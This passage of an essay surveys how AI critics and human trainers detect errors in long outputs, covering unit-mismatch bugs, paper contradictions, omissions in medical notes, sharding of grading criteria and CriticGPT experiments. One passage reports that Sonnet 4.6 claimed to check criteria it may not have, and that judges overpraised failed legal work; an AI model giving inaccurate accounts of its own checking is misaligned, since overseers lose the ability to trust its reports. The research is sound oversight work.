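Conflicts are common in careful work. *PRISMM-Bench* (2025) collects 384 real inconsistencies from 353 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Mismatches between a figure and the text are among the most frequent. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (2025) notes that someone editing one passage may not know what related passages say, which probably causes conflicts in long answers too.

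### A fee in the wrong unit

Suppose a user asks for a program that shows the price of an order, including a delivery fee of $4.99. The answer contains these functions, with a good deal of other code between them:

```python
def cart_total(items):
    return sum(item.price_cents for item in items)

def add_delivery(total):
    return total + 4.99

def format_total(total):
    return f"${total / 100:.2f}"

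print(format_total(add_delivery(cart_total(items))))
```

Each function is defensible alone. Programmers often store money in cents to avoid rounding errors, the fee is the one the user asked for, and dividing by 100 is the right way to display cents as dollars. But for a $20 book, the first function returns 2,000, the second adds the fee as 4.99 cents and returns 2,004.99, and the third displays $20.05 instead of $24.99. The result is plausible enough that a trainer could miss the error.

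A critic that quotes "return total + 4.99" and considers only that line might suggest making the fee a named constant, or warn that ordinary decimal numbers are risky for money. Both comments are reasonable, but neither mentions the bug. A critic that quotes the first function might suggest that it return dollars. If the trainer makes only that change, the program will display $0.25.

A correct critique has to connect the functions by explaining that "cart_total" returns cents, "add_delivery" adds dollars to them, and "format_total" treats the sum as cents. It should then recommend adding 499 instead of 4.99. Including the $20 example would help, and a trainer can confirm it by running the program.

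Using dollars everywhere and removing the division by 100 would also be a correct repair. No single line is therefore *the* error, which makes critiques harder to score. *AutoTrace* (2026), which traces security flaws between functions, describes a similar difficulty. When a program miscalculates a size and later writes too much data, a tool may correctly report the miscalculation as the cause but get no credit because the benchmark's answer key lists the write.

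### Why a critic like CriticGPT would miss it

CriticGPT attaches each comment to a quoted passage. A comment on "add_delivery" could still mention the other two functions, but CriticGPT's search rewards every quoted passage. Three separate complaints about three lines therefore get a larger bonus than one comment that explains how the lines conflict.

The procedure for creating training bugs also favoured errors in one place. Trainers inserted and described bugs individually, and they scored critiques on each bug separately. In McAleese and colleagues' example, a trainer changes code that makes several independent lists so that it uses " * n", which repeats the same list instead. Describing this bug requires mentioning only that expression. The procedure allowed bugs that involved several functions but did not encourage them.

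Trainers' ratings may have added to the problem, because claims that take longer to check may get less credit. Trainers can see at a glance whether a fee is a named constant, but they have to follow a value through three functions to confirm the mistake in the units. This is an inference from how the critic was trained, since McAleese and colleagues did not study dispersed errors.

### How quickly the combinations grow

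A critic looking for local errors in an answer with 40 passages has 40 passages to examine. An error that spans two passages could be in any of 40 × 39 / 2 = 780 pairs, and one that spans three could be in any of 40 × 39 × 38 / 6 = 9,880 groups. A model that reads the whole answer doesn't compare every pair in turn, but it has many more chances to overlook an error of this kind.

Developers sometimes cut a long answer into pieces and have a critic read each one separately, but the critic then can't detect a conflict between passages in different pieces. If the answer is cut into five equal pieces, two randomly placed passages fall in the same piece only about a fifth of the time, and three do so about one time in 25. The real odds may be better, because related passages are often close together.

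If the critic read the pieces two at a time, it would see every pair of passages together. Five pieces make ten pairs, each two-fifths as long as the answer, so the critic would have to read four times the answer's length. It could still miss an error that shows only when three pieces are read together.

### Bugs that cross functions and files

Many tests of bug detection include few or no dispersed errors. *Beyond Function-Level Analysis* (2026) points out that PrimeVul, a collection of security flaws, was designed to exclude fixes that changed several functions. *RepoDebug* (2025) includes bugs that it calls cross-file, but its example is one incorrect import statement that causes trouble in other files. A critic could explain that bug by quoting the one line, so the error is local rather than dispersed.

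*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested code reviewers on 174 real defects from open-source Python projects. Each reviewer saw the proposed change that had introduced a defect and the surrounding code. A language model had first removed defects that a reviewer couldn't infer from the code, and the researchers kept only those they could trace to a single proposed change. This made the answers clearer but probably removed many of the most dispersed defects. Even so, the best system, GPT-5-mini revising its own review, found only 33.7% of the defects.

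Every change in that test had a known defect, so the test can't show how often the reviewers report problems in code that has none. It does show that a critic can make useful comments and still miss most defects. Gemini Code Assist, a commercial reviewer, found only 8.1% of the known defects, although judges considered 78.0% of its comments useful.

*AACR-Bench* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) records how much context a reviewer would need to make each of 1,505 comments that engineers had confirmed. Half needed only the changed lines, about a third needed the whole file, and 233 (15%) needed other files or information about the change. GPT-5.2 found the largest share of the confirmed comments, 47.2%, but only 6.7% of the comments it wrote matched one of them. Some of the rest may have been valid points missing from the list. Claude Sonnet 4.5, working as an agent that chose which files to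 open, matched a confirmed comment with 39.9% of what it wrote but found only 10.1% of the confirmed comments.

Newer models can follow code between functions fairly well. *ICALL-BENCH* (2026) tests this skill on compiled programs. Claude Opus 5 made no verifiable mistake on 81% of the programs, and GPT-5.6 Sol made none on 72%. But a model that correctly traces the order total through all three functions may still miss that the total is in the wrong unit.

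A tool that fails to connect parts of a program can also raise false alarms. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026) describes one that arose because the tool had not fully followed the cleanup code in the calling function.

### Contradictions within long documents

People also find these errors hard to spot. *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs* (2026) cites psychological research in which readers struggled to notice contradictions in unfamiliar texts, especially when the conflicting passages were far apart. Trainers may therefore need the most help with dispersed errors, which critics have had the least practice finding.

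Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, planted 145 errors in 55 machine-learning papers and checked that a reviewer could detect each one. Most contradicted something elsewhere in the paper, but some were visible within a sentence, such as a result called significant despite "p = 0.08", which isn't significant by the usual standard. This allows a rough comparison of local and dispersed errors. Given text without figures, Pixtral-Large found 67% of the statistical errors but only 36% of the numbers that disagreed with another part of the paper. Qwen2.5-VL found 28% and 1%. Neither model detected any statement that reversed a trend shown elsewhere.

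The statistical errors may also have been easier to find because 0.05 is such a familiar threshold. Both models are old by late-2026 standards. They found 12.1% of all the errors when asked for an ordinary review and 22.2% when told to cross-check the paper. Alharbi gives no false-alarm rate, so the instruction to cross-check may have made the models more likely to report problems of any kind.

In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) planted 1,164 contradictions in 257 papers. They mapped how each paper's statements support one another, then counted the steps from each altered statement to a main claim. Review systems found fewer contradictions as this distance grew. The distance is logical, so two statements many steps apart may still be on the same page, and the drop may simply mean that the systems checked minor details less closely. People who checked a sample of the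 altered passages thought 34% of them didn't flow properly, so some planted contradictions may have been easier to notice than natural ones.

The clearest test, *LongHarness Bench* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), gave models 700 short, artificial memos, 15 of which conflicted with the others. In one example, a memo says that Ms. Lee teaches Algebra 101, a second gives her a slot on Monday at 9 a.m., and a third puts the teacher of that course on Friday at 2 p.m. The contradiction appears only when all three memos are read together.

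An answer counted as correct only if it listed exactly the right 15 memos. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 44% of the time when it read all the memos directly. Giving it a tool that retrieved related memos lowered this to 6%, because the tool often returned memos on the right subject that didn't complete the chain of evidence. When the model could write and run programs, it collected the facts in a table, combined them with a script, and succeeded every time.

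### Papers that disagree with their code

*SciCoQA* (Baumgärtner and Gurevych, 2026) tested whether models could find places where a scientific paper and its code disagree. It used 92 real discrepancies reported by other people and 543 artificial ones. The best models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 Mini, found 46.7% of the real discrepancies, and performance fell as the paper and code got longer.

The models made few false reports. For 20 papers, Baumgärtner and Gurevych checked the models' other findings and added the valid ones to the list of known discrepancies. Against this list, GPT-5 had a precision of 88.0% and a recall of 51.2%. The recall is probably too high, because the list omits discrepancies that both the models and the original reporters missed. An earlier checker, described in *To Err Is Human* (2025), looked for objective errors, including conflicts between tables and text, in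 2,500 published AI papers. According to Baumgärtner and Gurevych, it was also fairly precise but missed many errors.

When the researchers gave the leading models only the code, they still found about half as many real discrepancies as they did with both the paper and the code. Some repositories describe the method in their own documentation, and the models may have seen some of the papers in training. The 46.7% figure may therefore overstate how well models compare a new paper with its code.

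Discrepancies were easiest to find when the code left out a step that the paper described, and hardest when the paper left out an important step that was in the code. A model can check the code for each step in the paper, but code contains many details that no paper needs to mention, so it is harder to tell which omissions from the paper matter.

### Parts that are missing

*AbsenceBench* (2025) found that models often fail to identify deleted text even when given both the original and the shortened version. The deletions were simple, and a critic usually has no complete version to compare with.

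In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) studied a more realistic case, in which a model reads the transcript of a medical consultation and judges a note about it. They made pairs of notes that were identical except for a single error in one, then measured how often the judge gave the faulty note the lower score. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Eight versions of the judge were right 79–94% of the time when the error was an addition or alteration, but only 50–63% when it was an omission.

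Given one note at a time, as in real use, the best-scoring version flagged 8.3% of the notes with omissions and 6.5% of the sound notes. A version with a direct question about whether the note was complete flagged about 40% of the notes with omissions, but also 32% of the sound ones. Fox and colleagues explain that an omission leaves no text to point to. A critic that has to begin each comment with a quotation has the same problem.

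The table lists the best results from these tests. The percentages cannot be compared because the tasks and scoring rules differ.

| Test | Best result | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Known defects in code changes (Pereira and colleagues) | 33.7% found | Not measured on sound code |
| Confirmed code-review comments (Zhang and colleagues) | 47.2% found | 93.3% of comments matched nothing on the list |
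| Errors planted in papers (Alharbi) | 25% found, by Pixtral-Large with the cross-checking instruction | Not measured |
| Conflicting memos (Pham and colleagues) | 100% of sets exactly right, using a script | Any false alarm made the answer wrong |
| Real conflicts between paper and code (Baumgärtner and Gurevych) | 46.7% found | 12% of GPT-5's reports on a 20-paper sample |
| Facts missing from medical notes (Fox and colleagues) | 36.9% of faulty notes flagged, using a method described below | 6.2% of sound notes |

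None of these tests isolates small errors that add up or wrong plans carried out correctly. This may be because such errors are harder to plant. A program can change a number or delete a sentence, but giving an answer a wrong plan means rewriting most of it. How well critics find these two kinds of error is largely unknown.

### Giving the critic more to read, or a summary

Simply giving models more material seems to help little. In Zhang and colleagues' test, GPT-5.2's recall was 47.1% without retrieved related code and 47.2% with it. *Beyond Function-Level Analysis* also found that adding context naively was not effective, and Alharbi's models found fewer errors when they received a paper's figures along with its text.

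A summary of the whole answer could help a critic see its plan. In the tutoring example, the summary "compares pupils who signed up with pupils who didn't" exposes the flaw better than pages of statistics. But summaries lose details. The summary "adds up the prices, adds delivery and displays the total" fits both the faulty program and a correct one.

There is little evidence for this remedy. Teo and colleagues built an AI reviewer that reads a paper several times to understand it before criticizing it, and it detected many of the planted contradictions. They attribute the improvement partly to this design and partly to the underlying model, so the result is weak evidence for summaries in particular.

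### Listing the claims and checking them together

Pham and colleagues' result is good evidence for turning an answer into a list of facts and comparing them systematically. Using a script raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate from 44% to 100% and cut the cost from $1.17 to $0.58 per set of memos. The same set-up raised the success rate from 0% to 64% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and from 0% to 58% for GLM-5.3, but it didn't help Kimi-K2.6. A script helps only if the model first extracts the facts correctly.

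The memos suited this method because they stated relationships that fit easily in a table. In an essay, two claims may seem to conflict only because they use a word in different senses, so someone has to judge whether the conflict is real. If a model compares all 780 pairs of passages in an answer and wrongly flags 1% of the sound ones, it will raise about eight false alarms. Comparing pairs would also miss the contradiction about Ms. Lee, which only appears when three memos are read together, so a useful table has to combine facts as well as list them.

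Lists also help with omissions. Fox and colleagues had a model list the facts in the transcript and then check whether each was in the note. This flagged 24.6% of the notes with omissions and 2.7% of the sound ones. Doing all of this in a single prompt flagged 36.9% and 6.2%, respectively. Both methods did poorly when the note mentioned the missing fact elsewhere, such as when it left an examination finding out of the examination section but referred to it in the diagnosis.

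Changing the judge may help nearly as much. When Fox and colleagues gave one of their ordinary prompts to a Gemini model, it flagged 19–21% of the notes with omissions and at most 3.6% of the sound ones. The Gemini model could run only with extended reasoning, and the original judges ran without it, so either the model or the extra reasoning could explain the difference. Fox works for Composo, a company that runs a similar judge in production, but an independent clinician graded some of the related findings and agreed closely with the study's severity ratings.

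To check an answer to a user's question, the critic would have to make its list from the question. It could then notice that a requested feature is missing, but it might not notice that the program lacks a security check nobody asked for.

### Testing the whole program

A program with a dispersed bug can pass every test of its individual functions. In the order example, each function gives the correct result when tested alone. "cart_total" returns 2,000, "add_delivery" adds 4.99 to the number it receives, and "format_total" turns 2,499 into $24.99. But a test that sends a $20 order through the whole program fails.

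*LLM-Based Invariant Testing for Software Functional Bugs* (2026) provides some support for broader tests. An invariant is a property that should hold for every input, for example that adding delivery should raise the displayed price by $4.99. LISA, which uses language models to write tests of invariants, found 12 of 25 historical bugs in five software libraries, while a system that wrote one test for each function found 3. The second system often replaced other parts of the program with stand-ins, which can hide the kind of conflict that causes a dispersed bug.

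The sample is small, and some of its bugs may not have been dispersed. Still, this is a promising way to report dispersed errors in programs that can run, because a trainer who sees $20.05 instead of the correct $24.99 doesn't have to trace the units through the code.

### Training critics on errors in several places

*ProReviewer* (2026) describes a small model trained to investigate papers before reviewing them. On 115 papers, each with one planted error in a finding, result or conclusion, 27% of the model's reviews mentioned the error. The rate was 21% for a much larger model prompted to follow a reviewing procedure, and 5% or less for other reviewers trained by imitation.

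The gap between 27% and 21% is only about seven papers. A review also got credit for mentioning the error whether or not its other criticisms were true. ProReviewer sometimes recorded an error in its notes but left it out of the final review. Training it to report more of what it records in its notes might help, but would probably also produce more false alarms.

These results don't show whether training on dispersed errors makes the difference. To find out, a developer could train two copies of the same critic, one on bugs that a single quotation can explain and one on bugs that require several, then test both on natural errors of each kind. The second set of bugs need not be much harder to produce. Alharbi and Teo and colleagues made theirs by changing one passage while leaving the evidence against it elsewhere in the paper. Each change would also give trainers a reference bug.

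Planted errors may be a reasonable substitute for natural ones when comparing critics. Across the 22 models that Baumgärtner and Gurevych tested, recall on artificial discrepancies correlated at 0.94 with recall on real ones. However, the artificial ones were easier. GPT-5, which had also generated them, found 70.0%, while the best score of any model on real discrepancies was 46.7%. A critic's score on planted errors therefore probably overstates how many natural errors it would find.

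## Long answers and many requirements at once

A longer answer takes longer to check and usually has more requirements to meet. Models now review work far longer than the altered answers used to train CriticGPT, which averaged 396 tokens. In a 2026 experiment, described below, models checked legal work against contracts with a median length of 34,000 tokens, about 86 times the average length of those answers. The longest contract had 183,000 tokens. Each research project in the same experiment had between 100 and 2,000 requirements.

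McAleese and colleagues' reviewers took around fifty minutes per short answer. At that pace, reviewing a 34,000-token contract would take about 72 hours. People instead skim, search and rely on the contract's structure, but each shortcut leaves parts of the document unchecked.

Critiques can get longer too. Model-written critiques of the altered answers averaged 310 tokens, more than three-quarters the length of the answers, while human critiques averaged 126. At the same ratio, a model's critique of the median contract would be about 27,000 tokens long. A critic of long work therefore has to choose which problems to mention, and a trainer can't easily check what it left out.

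### Many verdicts in one pass

A long document and a long list of requirements are separate difficulties, though they often come together. Decision load is the number of separate verdicts an evaluator must give in one pass. *Sharding Prevents LLM Oversight Failures and Adversarial Exploitation* (Akinwande, Kolter and Nayebi, 2026) varied decision load while keeping the document the same.

Their main test used PaperBench, in which AI systems try to reproduce published research and experts mark each item on a long checklist as met or unmet. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.8 grade one submission with 116 criteria, and smaller random sets of the same criteria, in three ways:

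- one call judged all the criteria;
- one call judged all the criteria with a larger output limit and an instruction to work through them one at a time;
- a separate call judged each criterion, which the researchers call sharding.

Every call saw the whole submission. The researchers compared the model's verdicts with the experts' using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement that would happen by chance:

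κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If a model and an expert agree on 85% of the criteria and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.70. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Correcting for chance matters when most verdicts are the same. If experts mark 90% of the criteria as unmet, a model that always answers "unmet" agrees with them 90% of the time, but its kappa is 0.

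| Criteria in the set | One call per criterion | One call | One call, larger budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.748 | 0.631 | 0.708 |
| 16 | 0.731 | 0.671 | 0.691 |
| 32 | 0.757 | 0.569 | 0.636 |
| 64 | 0.746 | 0.599 | 0.632 |
| 116 | 0.789 | 0.604 | 0.598 |

If chance agreement were 50%, the single call's 0.604 in the last row would mean about 23 wrong verdicts out of 116, and the separate calls' 0.789 would mean about 12.

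Separate calls did better at every size, but this table is weaker evidence of overload than its last row suggests. With all the criteria in one call, Opus 4.8's agreement barely fell as the number of criteria rose from 8 to 116. The gap widened partly because the separate calls scored higher on the full set, and load can't explain that because each call always had one criterion. The decline was much clearer in another run with a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose one-call agreement dropped from 0.772 with 16 criteria to 0.553 with 116.

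The token limits were also less equal than the researchers' description suggests. With 116 criteria, the larger single call had a limit of 8,000 output tokens, or about 69 per criterion, while each separate call had a limit of 1,500. Still, the tighter limit probably wasn't the main problem, because Akinwande and colleagues report that raising it alone changed kappa by at most 0.04.

The best result also took relatively little computation. Sonnet 4.6 reached 0.860 when it judged the criteria in groups of 32, compared with 0.734 for one criterion at a time and 0.697 for all of them at once. Four such groups cover 116 criteria, and their combined output could be at most 6,000 tokens at the study's standard limit. They also required about one twenty-third as much input text as separate calls for each criterion, because every call has to include the submission. It is unclear why groups did better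 than single criteria, but perhaps neighbouring items help a model understand how strictly to read the checklist.

Dividing the work into separate calls can partly make up for a weaker model. Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.75 this way, while the stronger Opus 4.6 scored 0.68 in one ordinary call and 0.75 with the larger budget.

The legal test gave a similar but smaller result. Lawyers had graded legal documents against professional checklists, and the models judged the same items after reading the full source contract. Opus 4.8's agreement with the lawyers was 0.672 when it judged four criteria in one call, 0.685 with twelve and 0.538 with twenty. Dividing each full checklist into groups of four raised agreement from 0.612 to 0.655. The test had only thirteen legal tasks, and the 95% interval for that gain runs from 0.004 to 0.091, so the true benefit could be close to zero.

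### Where dividing the criteria gains little

A capable model can handle some kinds of work even in large quantities. Akinwande and colleagues put up to 64 proposed code fixes into one call and asked Opus 4.8 which were faulty. The chance that it would rate a faulty fix as more suspect than a sound one rose from 75% with 8 fixes to 83% with 64, and splitting the fixes across several calls lowered it slightly. The researchers explain that the model could judge each fix by reading it directly, without having to understand all the others.

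The result was similar for easy facts. When models checked 30 facts from a biography instead of 10, their agreement with human labels fell somewhat, but it fell by the same amount when the 30 facts were divided among several calls, so the larger sets may have contained harder facts.

Whether a given list is too long also depends on the model. In a third domain, models answered 22 standard questions about possible bias in clinical trials. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model tested, improved from 0.340 to 0.416 when each question was asked in a separate call. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 didn't improve. In a separate comparison, dividing the questions lowered Opus 4.8's agreement by 0.053 relative to one larger call.

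Dividing the criteria can also improve a very bad judge only slightly. On a second research submission, with 174 criteria, Sonnet 4.6's agreement with the experts rose from a kappa of 0.046 to 0.165. The gain is statistically clear, but a judge with agreement that low is still too unreliable to label training data.

Akinwande and colleagues summarise these results with a simple model. The chance that a judge catches a real failure is

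ρ × g(b/n) × h(n)

where n is the number of verdicts in the call and b is the call's budget. The term ρ is the chance that anyone could expose the failure from the evidence provided. The function g rises with the budget per verdict, while h stays near 1 until the judge reaches its capacity and then falls. A larger budget raises g, but only a shorter list raises h. Neither helps if ρ is low, which may be why the second submission went so badly.

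The researchers tested Haiku 4.5 on lists of two-digit multiplications, some with wrong answers. With 128 tokens allowed per sum, its kappa was 0.839 for 8 sums, 0.639 for 16 and 0.615 for 32, which is consistent with load having a separate effect. But the model scored perfectly, even on 64 sums, when it had a larger budget and was told to work through them one at a time. The same instruction had no effect on Opus 4.8's performance on the 116 research criteria.

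Akinwande and colleagues had Opus 4.8 fill in a table with a supporting quotation and a verdict for every research criterion, a format similar to CriticGPT's. The table raised agreement from 0.638 to 0.729 with 32 criteria but lowered it from 0.619 to 0.570 with 116. Requiring a quotation for each criterion therefore doesn't guarantee a careful check when there are more than a hundred.

A judge given too many criteria at once seems to wrongly reject good work more than it misses failures. In an audit, Sonnet 4.6 had to state which criteria it had checked. On the submission with 174 criteria, it reported checking 16% and wrongly rejected 74% of the criteria that the work had met. The models that rejected sound restaurant recommendations when they were unsure behaved similarly. Skipped checks can't fully explain the wrong rejections, because on the submission with 116 criteria, Sonnet 4.6 reported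 checking everything and still wrongly rejected 29% of the criteria that the work had met. Its reports of what it checked may also be unreliable.

This method suits critics mainly because it divides the questions and leaves the text whole, so in every call the model can still compare any part of the work with any other.

The method is harder to apply to critique than to grading, because a critic usually has no checklist. The critic has to decide what an answer should contain, and no call will check a requirement it leaves out. Each extra call also asks the critic to look for problems, which may itself prompt false claims. Akinwande and colleagues tested yes-or-no graders, so their results don't show how many more false criticisms a critic would write if its work were split across calls.

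Human evaluators also have to make many judgments per task. OpenAI's form for comparing critiques asked six questions about each of four critiques, so a trainer gave at least 24 ratings, plus a written explanation, for a single short piece of code. Smaller batches might make those ratings more reliable, but the experiments tested Claude models, and people may not benefit in the same way.

### Finding the first wrong step

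Many long answers are chains of steps, in which one mistake can make every later step wrong. Researchers often test critics on such answers by asking for the earliest wrong step. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* defines this task in the usual way. The checker receives a problem and a list of steps, and returns the number of the first incorrect step, or −1 if all the steps are correct.

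*The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) stresses that the first visible inconsistency may come well after the mistake that caused it. Suppose step 3 of a solution converts a car's speed of 72 km/h to 2 metres per second instead of 20. The next eight steps use the wrong speed correctly. Step 12 then concludes that the car takes seven and a half minutes to cross a 900-metre bridge, which looks absurd. A critic that flags step 12 as the error has detected a real problem but misplaced it. A trainer who checks the division in step 12 will find it correct, and may dismiss the critique even though the solution is wrong.

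The final answer is not a reliable guide either. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), which studies physics solutions, points out that a solution can contain a false step and still reach the right answer. Its checkers either look for the first error in a whole solution or judge one step at a time with the later steps hidden. The second method requires only one verdict at a time, but it hides clues such as the absurd crossing time.

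It also gives false alarms more chances to occur. Suppose a checker wrongly flags a sound step with probability f and catches the wrong step with probability d, independently each time. To locate an error at step k, it must pass the k − 1 sound steps before it and then catch the error, which happens with probability

(1 − f)^(k − 1) × d

If a checker stops at the first step it flags, and flags 2% of sound steps and 80% of wrong ones, it finds an error at step 5 about 74% of the time but one at step 40 only about 36% of the time. It would also flag something in 64% of sound solutions with 50 steps. The checker judges each step equally well, so length alone causes the decline. This calculation treats mistakes as independent, which real ones aren't, but a step-by-step critic of long work clearly needs a very low rate of false alarms.

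Experiments in 2023 with a test called BIG-Bench Mistake showed that language models were poor at locating a reasoning error but could often correct it once told where it was. The claim that models are poor at finding errors is now out of date as a general statement, since DeepSeek's verifier and Anthropic's security scanner, both described earlier, found many real faults. It is less certain whether models still correct errors better than they find them, because checking this requires testing the same recent model with and without the error's location. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) still uses BIG-Bench Mistake, and adds a test closer to how current models work, which inserts faulty reasoning into a model's own thinking and checks whether the model recovers as it continues.

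### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

A critic can reject a flawed answer without finding the flaw. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) argue that most earlier research on oversight overlooked this because it measured whether judges reached the correct verdict, not whether they identified the error. They built five datasets covering medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban, the invented language they also used in their confirmation-bias experiments. The datasets include expert notes on what is wrong with each flawed solution.

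Specialists, most with doctorates, edited flawed solutions to the science questions to make the errors subtle enough to fool a non-expert with internet access. Each solution had to have one clear first error, and the researchers recorded its step number. This requirement makes scoring easier, but it excludes answers whose errors have no single location.

For the programming dataset, GPT-4 wrote arguments for and against 648 solutions to programming problems, and two programmers examined each argument. They found problems in 323 of the arguments on the correct side, nearly half. Recchia and colleagues wrote some of the prompts to demand a particular verdict, so this isn't the rate for ordinary critiques. But it shows that a critic's correct verdict is weak evidence that its explanation is also correct.

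Recchia and colleagues then tested how well five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, could find the errors. Results varied widely between models and datasets, and on some tasks experts outperformed the best model. All five models are old by late-2026 standards, so the datasets are now more useful than the scores.

The datasets also vary the subject rather than the length. The 452 arguments in the dataset that covers law, surgery and Lojban average about eleven sentences, far less than a contract or a code repository. *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (2025) uses much longer material, the full reasoning of models such as DeepSeek-R1. That reasoning contained so many small steps that the researchers grouped them into sections before people marked the errors. This made the job manageable, but the labels are less exact because each one covers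 a section rather than a single step.

Logs of an agent's work are probably even harder to critique. A wrong command early in a task may change files, so that a later command fails for reasons that can't be seen in the command itself. To find the cause, a critic has to track the state of the computer as well as follow the argument. These tests of mathematical, medical and scientific reasoning don't cover that skill, so good scores on them would be limited evidence that a critic can review an agent's work.

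### High marks for a failed legal exam

Long, polished work can also win undeserved praise. The exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which settles disputes over public contracts, gives candidates two hours to write a legal judgment. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) had three models write the judgment. The official examining committee and GPT-4o both graded the models' work, and GPT-4o had the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis.

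| Author of the judgment | Committee's total | GPT-4o's total | Committee on use of law | GPT-4o on use of law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 | 0 | 28 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 | 0 | 28 |
| Bielik 2.6, a small Polish model | 8 | 85 | 0 | 28 |

The totals are out of 100, with a pass mark of 50, and the marks for use of law are out of 30. All three judgments failed, and all contained errors serious enough to disqualify them whatever their scores. Claude's judgment cited legal provisions that don't exist.

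The two sets of marks were much closer on style and language, where the committee gave 7, 7 and 3 out of 10 and GPT-4o gave all three 8. Nearly all of the disagreement was about substance. GPT-4o's marks for the best and worst judgments differed by only five points, while the committee's differed by 29. A reward based on GPT-4o's marks would have given the weakest model almost the same reward as the others, and so little signal to improve.

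Karp and colleagues report that the polished judgments at first seemed legally valid to the examining committee too, and that its members found the faulty reasoning when they read more closely. An expert evaluator without time for that closer reading might be fooled.

This case covers only three texts and one grader, GPT-4o, which was already an older model. It also seems different from the overload that Akinwande and colleagues describe. GPT-4o had only eight criteria to score and accepted bad work, while the overloaded Claude models mostly rejected good work. Dividing the criteria among calls might not have helped if GPT-4o couldn't recognise misapplied law even when given the correct analysis.

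### What length does to human reviewers

There is much less evidence about people. *When the Chain Breaks* studied people diagnosing errors in models' reasoning. Many found the reasoning too long, repetitive and badly structured to understand clearly. They also struggled when a model corrected itself, because they lost track of which premises supported the conclusion.

To cope, some participants in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) examined the initial plan, others the key assumptions or results, and others passages where the model repeated itself. Several reviewers with different habits might therefore find more errors together than one would alone. But if only one person checks each answer, whether an error gets caught may depend on who checks it. One participant wanted what is essentially a critic, a tool that reviews every step and flags possible errors.

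These reports describe difficulty rather than accuracy, and people who feel overwhelmed may still reach the right verdict. The expert notes in *FindTheFlaws* give a better idea of how reliable close reading is. For the surgical questions, two medically trained reviewers independently judged every sentence of 220 short arguments, often consulting the internet. At least one reviewer found fault with 1,077 of the 2,383 sentences, but both did so for only 598, so they disagreed about whether there was a problem in 20% of all sentences.

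That is about two disputed sentences in an eleven-sentence argument, which two reviewers could discuss. At the same rate, a 500-sentence report would have about a hundred. The rate might rise as reviewers tire, or fall because long reports contain more routine material. To find out, researchers could place the same error in short and long versions of an answer, give each version to different reviewers with time in proportion to its length, and compare how often they find it.

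## Tasks that experts misjudge even with model help

Experts can also misjudge short answers. They may have too little time to check the answer or lack the knowledge needed to check it. There may also be no agreed standard for a correct answer, or the standard may be wrong. A critic helps most when time is short, because it can point the expert to the right line. It can supply missing knowledge, but the expert then has to trust the critic or learn enough to confirm the information. It helps least when there is no agreed standard, because people then have to decide what they want from an answer.

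### Two solutions and twenty minutes

McAleese and colleagues tested whether critiques lead to correct verdicts in an experiment they describe only in the appendix to the CriticGPT paper. They used hard, competition-style programming problems, where a suite of tests decides whether a solution passes. ChatGPT attempted the problems many times, until the researchers had pairs of solutions, one that passed and one that failed. An early critic, about the size of GPT-4, then wrote one critique of each solution. Trainers from OpenAI's usual pool had 20 minutes to decide which solution was correct and could not run any code.

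The trainers' accuracy fell sharply as the problems got harder. Those who saw critiques did very slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers call their findings "broadly negative".

The conditions were harder than in the paper's main experiments, where reviewers typically took more than twice as long and could run the code. The critic also lacked the search procedure that made CriticGPT's critiques more comprehensive. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how much a better critic could help a trainer with more time, but it is the only one in the paper that scores verdicts on answers rather than preferences between critiques.

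McAleese and colleagues suspect that an imbalance in computation caused the problem. They had to sample many solutions to find problems that were hard for trainers under a reasonable time limit, but they sampled only one critique of each solution in a pair. The critic couldn't find the bugs that remained.

If ChatGPT solves a problem once in 200 attempts, the failing solution in the pair is typical of its output. This is another reason to expect the result, because a critic from the same family of models would tend to make the same mistake.

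More computation for the critic might help, but the researchers did not study this much. If one critique had a 10% chance of identifying the bug, eight independent critiques would have a 57% chance of identifying it at least once. But the trainer would have 16 critiques to read in 20 minutes, eight for each solution, and if the passing solution is correct, none of its eight could identify a real bug. Something would therefore have to filter the critiques before the trainer read them.

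Complaints about the correct solution matter as much as missed bugs in this kind of test. Suppose the critic alleges a serious bug in a share a of the failing solutions and a share b of the passing ones. A trainer who always sides with the critic, and guesses when it flags both solutions or neither, is right with probability

1/2 + (a − b)/2

A critic can flag nearly every wrong solution and still be almost useless for choosing between a correct solution and a wrong one. If it flags 90% of wrong solutions but also 80% of correct ones, a person who relies on its flags, and guesses when they don't distinguish the two solutions, will choose correctly only 55% of the time.

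Extra computation may not be enough to make a model good at finding faults. Recchia and colleagues cite work by Sinha and colleagues (2025) in which language models often failed to show that a subtly wrong program was wrong, even when they could write a correct one from scratch. If so, finding faults is partly a separate skill, which a model still needs to learn even if it can solve the problem itself. Training does seem to help with more ordinary bugs. McAleese and colleagues roughly estimate that ChatGPT would have needed 30 times as much pre-training computation to catch inserted bugs as well as their specially trained critic did.

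They still think the competition problems are a promising test. Unaided accuracy falls so clearly with difficulty that a good enough critic would have plenty of room to show an improvement.

### People who outperformed both themselves and the model

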